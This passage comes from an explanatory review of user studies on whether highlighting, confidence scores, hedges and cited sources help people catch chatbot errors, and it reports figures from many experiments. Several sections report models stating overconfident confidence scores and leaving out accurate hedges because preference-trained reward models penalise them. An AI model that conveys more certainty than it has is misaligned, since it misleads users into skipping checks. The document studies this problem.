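| Average time, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests that the finished code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters the programmer added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Likely-edit marks had the best result in every row, but with 30 participants, only some of the differences are statistically reliable. Programmers were significantly faster with likely-edit marks than with probability marks, and they added significantly less code than with no marks. The time difference between likely-edit marks and no marks narrowly missed significance, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hides part of the effect, because it cut off 70% of participants when they had no marks or probability marks, but only 44% when they had likely-edit marks.

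Vasconcelos and colleagues also compared the same tokens with and without marks, because programmers would change a badly broken token even without a mark. Programmers changed or removed about 65% of the likely-edit tokens when they were marked and about 47% when they weren't. For improbable tokens, the figures were 26% and 23%. People mostly disregarded marks that didn't suggest a plausible change. One participant said there were so many probability marks that they amounted to noise, and added, "I completely ignored it."

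The likely-edit marks came from people who had already repaired the same code, so they were close to the best possible. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to new code from records of past edits, and it would make more mistakes. Participants still rated the marks' usefulness at only 3.9 out of 7. Some knew where to look but not whether to delete, add or rewrite code.

Some programmers may also have relied too much on the marks. Deleting the marked zero in the base-7 code made it pass all the tests but left a fault that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers with likely-edit marks stopped there, about the same share as in the other two groups. But those three submitted their code after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 for the programmers who made the same mistake without marks. With so few people, that difference is only a reason to investigate further.

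### Marks for missing text

Highlighting can't mark text that an answer leaves out, but software can show the missing text if it has a copy. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes this approach at Accenture, a consulting company. According to Fortune (2024), 140 of the company's research professionals used ChatGPT output to prepare two executive summaries. Highlighting indicated correct passages, possible errors and omissions. Material from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out appeared in blue below its response, according to MIT Sloan.

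One group saw all three kinds of highlighting, one saw two kinds and one saw none. The researchers counted the inaccuracies and omissions that people found and measured how long they took. They report that two kinds of highlighting led people to examine the text more carefully and catch both types of error. They concluded that a little friction can improve accuracy without significantly lengthening the task.

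The experiment is useful support for highlighting because the participants were professionals doing a task that resembled their own work. It is weaker support for any particular detector. Fortune calls the highlighting part of a hypothetical tool, so the experiment tested how people respond to marks rather than how well software can place them. The blue text also depended on the prompt containing the missing material. Comparing a treatment plan with the prompt would not reveal that the plan lacks a necessary test if the prompt never mentioned the test.

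### Marks on medical answers

Villavicencio and colleagues found no gain in accuracy. They gave eight hard medical questions to 192 Americans, nearly all with a university degree and none with a medical job. An answer from GPT-4o mini accompanied each question, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding on their own answer. One group saw no marks, and another saw red shading on improbable words. A third saw the answer as a diagram, with a central claim and arguments for and against it, and the model's stated uncertainty beside each. (A fourth group saw one score for the whole answer.)

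People who saw shaded words ended up agreeing with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw no marks. By the researchers' model estimates, agreement rose about equally for right answers (from 83% to 89%) and wrong ones (from 52% to 57%). Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, the gains and losses cancelled out, and final accuracy was 65% with shading and 66% without.

The same shifts would look much better with a more accurate model. If nine answers in ten were right and readers followed both right and wrong answers 6 points more often, their accuracy would rise by almost 5 points. They would still have found no extra errors. The gain would come from deferring more to a model that was usually right, but in a study that measured only accuracy, the highlighting would get the credit.

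It seems strange that red shading would increase agreement. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marking individual words provides "local reassurance" and so makes people more willing to accept the answer. Perhaps the unmarked words look more certain by contrast, which would resemble the implied truth effect in the headline experiments. But the increase barely reached statistical significance, and the study compared several other outcomes, so the result is better evidence that the shading failed to help than that such shading generally makes people more trusting.

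By contrast, people who saw the diagram opened fewer links and made fewer web searches than people who saw no marks, but they didn't agree with the AI more often. They were also less sure of their own answers (3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25) and no more accurate. Some apparently treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. One participant said they hadn't verified an answer because the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information.

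This is a risky substitute because the uncertainty figures came from the same model as the answer. If the model was confidently wrong about a step, the diagram showed that step as sound and gave the reader less reason to look elsewhere. The researchers kept these cases to reflect what current methods produce.

### Words, phrases or whole sentences

The medical experiment can't show how finely to mark an answer. Words were shaded according to token probabilities, while the diagram used figures the model generated when prompted. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail needs its own method and display, which is reasonable for a test of realistic designs. But nobody can tell whether the size of the marked unit, the source of the scores or the look of the page caused the differences in results.

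*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of highlighting the same text. Across two experiments, 208 IBM employees saw a question, an answer and a source text they could assume was accurate. One question asked which films Beyoncé had appeared in and with whom, and about half of the answer was wrong. Participants rated several designs, some of which coloured the whole answer on a scale from red (contradicted by the source) to green (supported), while others coloured only the doubtful parts or added a number to each part. Each design had one version that marked single terms and another that marked phrases.

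People liked having every phrase coloured best. In the first experiment, 53% preferred marked phrases and 27% preferred marked terms. Marking terms was less helpful in the second experiment, where the answers contained 17 or 39 marked terms instead of 10. Participants rated an answer with every term coloured as harder to check than plain text (4.2 out of 7 compared with 4.8). Colouring every phrase made checking seem easier in the first experiment, but the improvement in the second was not significant.

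Trust also rose when every phrase was coloured, from 2.6 to 3.3 out of 7 in the first experiment and from 2.8 to 3.7 in the second. This is surprising, because people had just learned that much of the answer was wrong, but they may have been rating the whole system, including its ability to point out its mistakes. Do and colleagues think the marks may have helped people reach a suitable level of trust, because trust fell among those who had first considered the answer accurate and rose among those who had considered it inaccurate.

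That evidence is weak, because only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had considered the answer accurate. When researchers select people for unusually high or low first ratings, their later ratings also tend to move towards the average, even if the highlighting has no effect. More importantly, the experiments did not measure how many errors people found. They asked for opinions about the designs, which are a good guide to which highlighting people would leave switched on.

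Highlighting phrases rather than single words is practical because it gives readers a whole claim to look up. A reader can check whether Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1901, but can't check "1901" alone. Highlighting a whole sentence can flag too much, because a long sentence may contain four sound claims and one false one.

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, asked 12 people to read long AI answers and highlight whatever seemed uncertain. The readers highlighted single details, sentences, entire passages and links between statements. One noticed that an answer dated the observation of an astronomical object to 1054 but its first detection to 1968. Each date could seem plausible by itself, so a highlighter that scores each claim separately could miss such a contradiction.

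### Helping readers choose what to check

Two early prototypes tried to do more than colour words, and Spatharioti and colleagues describe both as promising ways to reduce overreliance. HILL, an interactive system, alerts users to possibly unreliable information. Its developers tested it on a standard set of questions. RELIC compares several samples of a long answer to help users judge the answer's claims.

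Mei and colleagues took this idea further with a tool they also call U-Lens. It shows a ranked list of doubtful points beside a long answer. It explains what might be wrong with each point, such as a confusion between two locations, and suggests a way to check it. The tool can mark a relation between statements as well as a single detail.

In a test of U-Lens, 18 people aged 18 to 26 imagined preparing background material for a teammate. Each participant worked on two answers and could check only five points in each. They used U-Lens for one answer, and for the other they had a label on every sentence that rated its support as low, medium or high.

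| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text with no error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Total time | 28.8 min | 22.3 min |
| Correct judgements of the checked text | 62.5% | 72.5% |

U-Lens saved time and almost eliminated wasted checks, but the improvement in judgements was not statistically significant. Participants using U-Lens misjudged more than a quarter of the points they checked, even though they could open Wikipedia or ask another model. Their accuracy was surprisingly low. About 97% of those points contained an error, so marking every one as wrong would have scored about 97%.

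The experiment shows that U-Lens beats sentence labels, but it doesn't compare U-Lens with plain text, because both versions of the task included marks. The measures also cover only the points that people chose to check, so they don't show whether people missed more errors elsewhere. Thirteen participants said the tool drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were right, such as a birthplace. But six worried that it interrupted their reading or narrowed their attention, and one admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully.

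### Removing doubtful text instead

A system that suspects a statement is false could leave it out. Some participants in the programming study wondered why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes instead of hiding them. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested this idea with 148 IBM employees who read ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people. Human annotators had already found that 43% of the facts in the biographies were wrong.

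A biography might say that someone "studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", when the part about Paris is false. One version of the text highlighted the false part in orange, and another highlighted the true part in blue. A third replaced the false part with dots in brackets, and a fourth made it vague, saying that the person moved "to another country in the 1950s". After reading, participants judged whether a separate statement about the person was true, and they could follow a link to the Wikipedia article.

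| Version of the biography | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No marks | 78% |
| False content in orange | 66% |
| True content in blue | 78% |
| False content removed | 86% |
| False content made vague | 90% |

Orange highlighting did significantly worse than removing false content or making it vague. Do and Geyer don't report a significant difference between orange highlighting and no marks, so the 12-point gap between them is not good evidence that highlighting does harm. But it is also hard to see any benefit in these figures, even though the marks were as accurate as human checking could make them and a reader who rejected everything in orange and accepted the rest would have been right nearly every time.

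Participants also trusted the system more when it removed false content or made it vague, at 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.2 for the unmarked version. The higher trust was justified in this experiment because the edited versions no longer contained the errors. The test may also have favoured the edited versions, because a false statement about Paris no longer matched anything in the biography, so people could reject it just because they hadn't read it there.

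A real detector would also remove true statements. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, it would delete 95 true claims along with the 40 false ones it caught. A reader who knows better can overrule a false alarm when a statement is highlighted, but never sees a statement that has been deleted. Vague wording loses less information, because "another country in the 1950s" is still true if the move to Paris turns out to be real. However, this rewriting requires a model that doesn't add new errors, and the researchers reviewed and corrected the rewritten biographies by hand.

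### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict between studies comes from differences in what the highlighting was based on. Four experiments highlighted improbable tokens. In the LSAT and jar experiment by Bo and colleagues, this did not significantly improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Programmers gained nothing from it, and readers of medical answers became no more accurate. Only the car experiment found a clear benefit, and its researchers had arranged for wrong figures to be improbable and right ones to be probable. Without that arrangement, token probability is a weaker guide to errors, and these results give little reason to build a highlighter on it alone.

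Good marks are still only the first step, because a reader has to check the marked passage and the check has to succeed. A rough formula for the share of errors that marks help readers correct is

m × c × r

where m is the share of errors that get a mark, c is the share of marked errors that readers check, and r is the share of those checks that reveal the error. In the car experiment, m and r were both close to 1 by design. About half of the people who saw a marked error in a full comparison asked again, so roughly half of such errors would be corrected. The marked groups' actual accuracy on that pair, 53% and 58%, was not far off.

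A more realistic detector, such as the probe by Obeso and colleagues, caught 72% of invented details. With that detector, readers who check half of the marks would correct 36% of the errors if every check succeeded, and 18% if only half did. The formula leaves out other errors that readers would catch unaided, which might be fewer if the marks made unmarked text seem safe.

How well people can check AI output depends heavily on the task. A programmer can run the code and see at once whether it works, and a car shopper needed only to ask for a number again. The medical questions were much harder to check because the researchers had chosen ones that most laypeople and popular search engines can't readily answer. One participant reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got only half of the questions right. Better highlighting would have shown that person where to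 look, but it wouldn't have made the evidence easier to judge.

The biography results don't fully fit this account. The marks were accurate and the Wikipedia article was one click away, yet orange highlighting brought no measurable gain. Too much of the text may have been orange for any passage to stand out. Or the marks may have discouraged checking, as the diagram did in the medical experiment. Readers with orange highlighting opened the link 37% of the time, compared with 58% for readers with no marks, but that difference was not significant. Neither explanation has much support yet.

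Most of these experiments also contained far more errors than readers would usually meet. Half of the medical answers were wrong, as were 43% of the facts in the biographies. In *Beyond the Chat*, a 2023 test of a text editor that warns about doubtful changes, a model alternated between ordinary edits and edits with subtle planted errors. Researchers need frequent errors to get results from a short session, but at these rates even a mediocre detector's marks are mostly right. If one claim in 20 were false, about 70% of the marks in the earlier example would be false alarms. Car shoppers asked again about half of the wrong answers when red usually meant a real mistake. None of these experiments shows how many would still ask after weeks of mostly false alarms.

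## Do confidence scores and hedged wording help people judge an answer?

A chatbot can express doubt about a whole answer, rather than particular words, with a confidence score or a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". Both make people believe the answer less, whether it is right or wrong, so they help only if the chatbot expresses doubt mostly about wrong answers.

### High and low confidence on the same answers

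Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The question was about gardening, physics or medicine, and the answer was right for some participants and wrong for others. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day and keeping it in direct sunlight. Another gave a starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, that was five times too high.

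Most participants also saw one of five indicators: a label reading high or low confidence, a more prominent bubble with the same message, a percentage (85% or 30%), a row of source icons, or source icons plus a confident or doubtful sentence in the answer. All participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

Among the roughly 4,100 people who saw some expression of confidence, belief averaged 3.77 for high-confidence answers and 3.62 for low-confidence ones. The averages for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The expressed confidence therefore affected belief about as much as whether the answer was correct, though both effects were small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation.

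Warren and colleagues showed that confidence labels change what people believe. But they assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answers were correct, so their experiment can't show that accurate labels improve people's judgement.

The two effects did not significantly interact, so a rough estimate can assume that they add up. In that case, putting high confidence on every correct answer and low confidence on every incorrect one would double the gap in belief between correct and incorrect answers, from about 0.15 points to 0.3. Doing the reverse would shrink the gap to almost nothing.

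The format of the indicator mattered little. Plain labels produced the highest initial trust and percentages the lowest, but people who saw an indicator often gave much the same ratings as people who saw none. This is partly because the average for each format combines high and low confidence, which have opposite effects on ratings. Participants also saw only one static screenshot each and had no decision to make, so they may have had little reason to pay attention to the indicator.

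In a separate survey of 1,000 users by Warren and colleagues, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health questions, compared with 59% for everyday questions. In the experiment, people rated medical answers as less accurate than the others, regardless of the confidence indicator. Warren and colleagues suggest that the indicators also had less effect on medical questions, but in their tests of the accuracy ratings, the effect of high or low confidence did not differ significantly between topics.

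### What people think "85% confident" means

Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage to a label because it seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what the confidence referred to:

- the chance that the answer is correct
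- the share of the answer that is accurate
- the share of the answer that comes from the cited source
- the amount of checking the chatbot has already done

Several people switched between interpretations of a confidence score during a single interview. If an answer contains 20 statements, a score of 85% could mean that the whole answer is probably right or that three of the statements are wrong. The riskiest interpretation is that the system has already checked the answer, because it gives people a reason not to check it themselves. One participant took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

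Researchers usually intend the first reading, on which a calibrated chatbot is right about 85% of the answers it scores at 85%. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and states only two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct answers | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 10 points |

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and weights each by its share of the answers:

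0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16

A perfectly calibrated chatbot would score 0. This one is overconfident at both levels, as miscalibrated chatbots usually are. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that all five models they tested on reasoning problems overestimated their chances of being right.

Overconfident scores lead readers to skip checks they should make. If a check is worth the effort whenever the chance of an error exceeds 20%, a reader who believes the 90% figure will not check the 60 answers labelled 90%, even though 18 of them are wrong. The developer could display 70% instead of 90% and 50% instead of 60%. The calibration error would then fall to zero, and the reader would know to check both groups.

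The new numbers would be no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, though, since the AUROC (counting ties as half) is 0.60 both before and after the change. The reader would know that about 18 of the 60 answers are wrong but couldn't tell which ones.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes the same problem in real systems. It reports that AUROC typically falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. In one of its examples, withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also removes more than half of the correct answers.

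These weaknesses may explain a disappointing result from the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. Participants who saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for each answer were less sure of their own answers than people who saw no score, but not reliably more accurate.

### Trust after a confident error

After participants in the screenshot experiment had rated the answer, Warren and colleagues told them whether it was correct. On a five-point scale, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Trust fell most after wrong answers with high confidence. People in the interviews had expected to react this way. They thought low confidence on a correct answer would be confusing but acceptable, but one said they would "probably not use AI again" after a confident error.

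High confidence raised people's initial belief in an answer, so they probably had further to fall, which may partly explain the larger drop. People who saw high confidence didn't necessarily end up trusting the chatbot less than those who saw low confidence. Warren and colleagues still suggest that designers should prefer cautious indicators, because people see following bad advice as worse than ignoring good advice.

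A game with repeated rounds gives that suggestion more support. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people answer 50 questions about obscure capital cities with help from a fictional AI called Marvin. Players could accept Marvin's answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or look the answer up later for no points. Feedback after each round let them learn how much to trust Marvin's wording.

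In one version, Marvin sounded sure whenever it was right and hedged whenever it was wrong. Players made the right choice 97% of the time. In a second version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Its wording matched its accuracy for the remaining 30, but players made the right choice in only 86% of those. In a third version, Marvin instead hedged on five correct answers early on, and players recovered fully, to 98%.

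The few confident errors apparently made the hedges less useful too, because people became slightly more willing to accept hedged answers, all of which were wrong. Each version had only 25 players. Zhou and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude people who weren't trying, so the 97% is probably higher than a typical group would score.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

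In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges that carried no information, unlike Marvin's perfectly informative hedges in the first version of the game. They asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them research the answers online. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions.

One group saw answers without hedges. Two others saw hedges on a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group had no AI help. The study's estimated averages were as follows:

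| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges produced smaller changes that were not significant. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't show that only first-person hedges work. People were less willing to use the system with first-person hedges than with impersonal ones, so a company may have a commercial reason to choose impersonal hedges, despite their smaller effects.

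People also explained the two kinds of hedge differently. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges put the uncertainty down to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a difficult question. A few people in either group thought the hedges were there to avoid liability or to make the AI seem more human, and such readers have less reason to check the answer.

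It may seem odd that randomly placed hedges improved accuracy. They did so because the AI was wrong so often that relying on it less was usually a good idea. On hedged answers, people were more likely to say they had searched the internet (34% compared with 23% for unhedged answers, in the first-person group). Kim and colleagues also compared accuracy on hedged and unhedged answers within each group:

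| | AI right: no hedge → hedge | AI wrong: no hedge → hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

With a first-person hedge, people lost 3.0 points when the AI was right and gained 8.4 when it was wrong. If e is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, the hedge improves accuracy overall when

8.4 × e > 3.0 × (1 − e)

which means that e must exceed about 26%. For impersonal hedges, the same calculation gives about 43%. In this experiment e was 50%, so both kinds helped. If only 10% of hedged answers were wrong, first-person hedges would lower accuracy by about 2 points and impersonal ones by about 9. These thresholds are rough, because they rest on an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error. But they show why a chatbot that is usually right shouldn't hedge on everything. It needs to save its hedges for answers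 that are much more likely than average to be wrong.

### What people infer when there is no hedge

People treat an unhedged answer as a confident one, so a chatbot that never mentions its confidence seems confident about everything. In another part of their study, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of an answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on it. Participants relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. With hedged openings, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

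*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information about a model's confidence is missing from its ordinary answers. The researchers recorded the probability that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o assigned to each of their answers. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, but not the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

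The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap: people's estimates were further from the models' actual accuracy than the models' probabilities were. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

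The researchers chose questions across the full range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. In everyday use, where more answers are correct, the same high expectations would overestimate the models' accuracy by less.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations as well as their wording. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, but no better at telling whether it was right. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could be due to chance. A long explanation after a hedge may therefore cancel part of the hedge's effect.

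### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

One remedy is to have the chatbot sound unsure when its internal probability is low and sure when it is high. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of doing so. Their second experiment used three levels of wording, "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure", and they selected only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates came closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better.

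This was a simulation, because the researchers balanced the three levels across questions and only afterwards selected the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. No participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence, although a summary by UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, gives the impression that they did. People who saw only matching wording might learn to rely on it more, as Marvin's players did.

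Matched wording helped participants judge the AI, but it did not improve the answers they chose themselves on the multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. In Kim and colleagues' study, hedges did improve participants' accuracy, probably because participants could search the web.

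#### Why models seldom hedge

Zhou and colleagues tested nine models in 2023 and found that they rarely expressed certainty or uncertainty unless asked, doing so in only 5% of their answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions. When the researchers asked for such wording, the models sounded sure more often than unsure, and 47% of the confident answers were wrong. The hedged answers were wrong 68% of the time, so the wording was somewhat informative, but not nearly enough for a reader to accept confident answers unchecked.

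Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to training on human preferences. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. One publicly available reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the underlying data, people chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Training on such scores teaches a chatbot to leave out hedges, even accurate ones.

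#### Whether newer models' hedges mean anything

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, concluded that models of that time conveyed their uncertainty poorly. Such tests assume that a model uses hedging words as people do. If a model used "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident, a reader who learned that pattern could still treat the word as a signal of confidence.

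Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, use hedging phrases consistently. They measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence by the share of its other sampled answers that did not contradict the sentence. They then used the average confidence for each hedging phrase to predict the model's confidence when the phrase appeared again.

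For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the new questions came from the same set, and by 0.26 when they came from a different set. A reader who learned how to interpret "probably" in GPT-5's answers to history questions could therefore be badly misled by the same word in its answers to medical ones.

The models ranked phrases in a fairly consistent order across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. With unhedged sentences left out, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. It makes sense to treat a hedge as a sign of some doubt, but not to read much into the choice between "probably" and "possibly". Liu and Cohan had told the models to hedge when uncertain, so their results don't show how often chatbots hedge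 without being told to.

Numerical confidence scores are no more dependable than hedged wording. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probabilities the models assigned to their chosen answers. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Many models gave nearly every answer a high score. Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, had a larger calibration error than untuned ones (0.287 compared with 0.191).

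A developer with access to the internal probabilities could display those instead, or use them to choose the wording. This would convey more of the model's uncertainty, but the chatbot would still state self-consistent errors without hedging.

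## Do sources and checking tools lead people to verify?

Most chatbot users say they check answers at least sometimes, but click records suggest they seldom open the sources. People who do open them often still keep a wrong answer. Even a perfect detector would therefore help only those readers who check what it flags and find the error.

### What people say they check

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, 39 said never and 14 said always. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had written. Few people compared several chatbots or asked the chatbot how confident it was. About 39% said an important or high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check.

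"Some of the time" could mean once a day or once a year, so the 94.7% figure is weak evidence of how many errors people catch. About 95% of respondents were also at least somewhat confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy, but participants in the swallowed-gum experiment rated slightly false answers nearly as highly as correct ones.

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 people which kinds of output they always verify. Of these, 68.0% said facts, 51.6% said numbers, 47.7% said work-related output and 36.6% said creative ideas, while 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. Someone who always checks facts may not check every answer, so these figures could be consistent with Warren and colleagues' 14 people in 1,000, even though they look very different. Pyae's respondents were also mostly students, many of them in computing or engineering, and two-thirds used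 chatbots daily.

Pyae found no detectable link between trusting chatbots and double-checking them. The correlation was 0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. It fell to −0.12 when Pyae left out five people who gave the same response to every item, so people who trust chatbots more may still check them slightly less. Pyae measured trust and double-checking with one question each, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

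### How often people open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses browsing records that 900 American adults agreed to share. The records covered nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. When an AI Overview appeared, people clicked a link inside it 1% of the time and an ordinary search result 8% of the time. Without an overview, they clicked an ordinary result 15% of the time. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether when an overview appeared (26% compared with 16%).

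Most of those searches probably didn't need a check. Someone looking up a shop's opening hours, for example, has little reason to read the source. Clicking on an ordinary result can also be a way of checking. Google shows overviews more often for some kinds of question than others, so the overviews may not explain the whole difference between 8% and 15%. But the 1% figure does mean that people rarely guard against errors in an overview by reading the sources it cites.

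People click on sources more in experiments, where they have a question to get right, but most still don't. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026), 38 of 57 participants opened none of the six links in a conversation about coffee and heart health. One participant explained that the point of a chatbot was "to get information in one place". A participant interviewed by Warren and colleagues said that being in a rush would be enough to put them off the extra work.

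### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A chatbot usually explains its answer and may add links to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of the two. They gave 308 Americans eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. Participants could open the sources but were told not to search the web themselves.

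The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

| What came with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them follow it less when it was wrong and apparently a little more when it was right. The effect of sources differed significantly between wrong and right answers, but the increase for right answers was not statistically significant by itself.

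In the first row, people followed wrong answers 11 points more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed. Sources helped despite this, and people who saw them followed right answers 5 points more often than wrong ones. But they still followed more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

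Because half of Theta's answers were wrong, explanations also look worse in the experiment than they would with a better model. If Theta had been right nine times in ten and people had reacted at the same rates, they would have answered 63% of questions correctly with the bare answer, 69% with sources, 72% with an explanation and 74% with both. Most of the gain from explanations would come from people accepting correct answers they would otherwise have rejected. People given explanations would still catch fewer of the errors than people given sources alone.

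#### Contradictions inside an answer

Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. On the Brazil question, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. People agreed with the self-contradictory wrong answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

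A contradiction is a useful warning sign because the reader can find it without an outside source. But the evidence comes from only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. About seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. Kim and colleagues expect contradictions to help less in long or technical answers, where they are harder to spot, and suggest software could highlight them.

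#### What opening a source achieved

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still got the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% when Theta gave no sources.

This result is disappointing because the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some people may have opened a page without finding the passage that mattered, and others may have skimmed it for something that agreed with Theta. It is unclear how much of the 13-point difference comes from reading the sources, since people who open links may be more careful in general.

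Sources reduced overreliance somewhat, even though most people never opened the links, but they also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants' confidence in their own final answer averaged 5.43 out of 7 with sources and 4.92 without them. Participants were also less likely to want to ask a follow-up question (47% with sources, 65% without).

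In a smaller preliminary study, 16 people used the real ChatGPT and could ask it anything. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them. One participant at first accepted ChatGPT's answer to a question about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, then checked the sources and found that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. Suggested prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong" helped much less. When participants repeated the tasks with these suggestions, they changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases.

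### A search engine beside the chatbot

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let people leave a chatbot and search the web, as they could outside an experiment. Each of 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions next to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, which had already given its answer. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. A button opened Google's results for the question, and participants could also use any other site or chatbot. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

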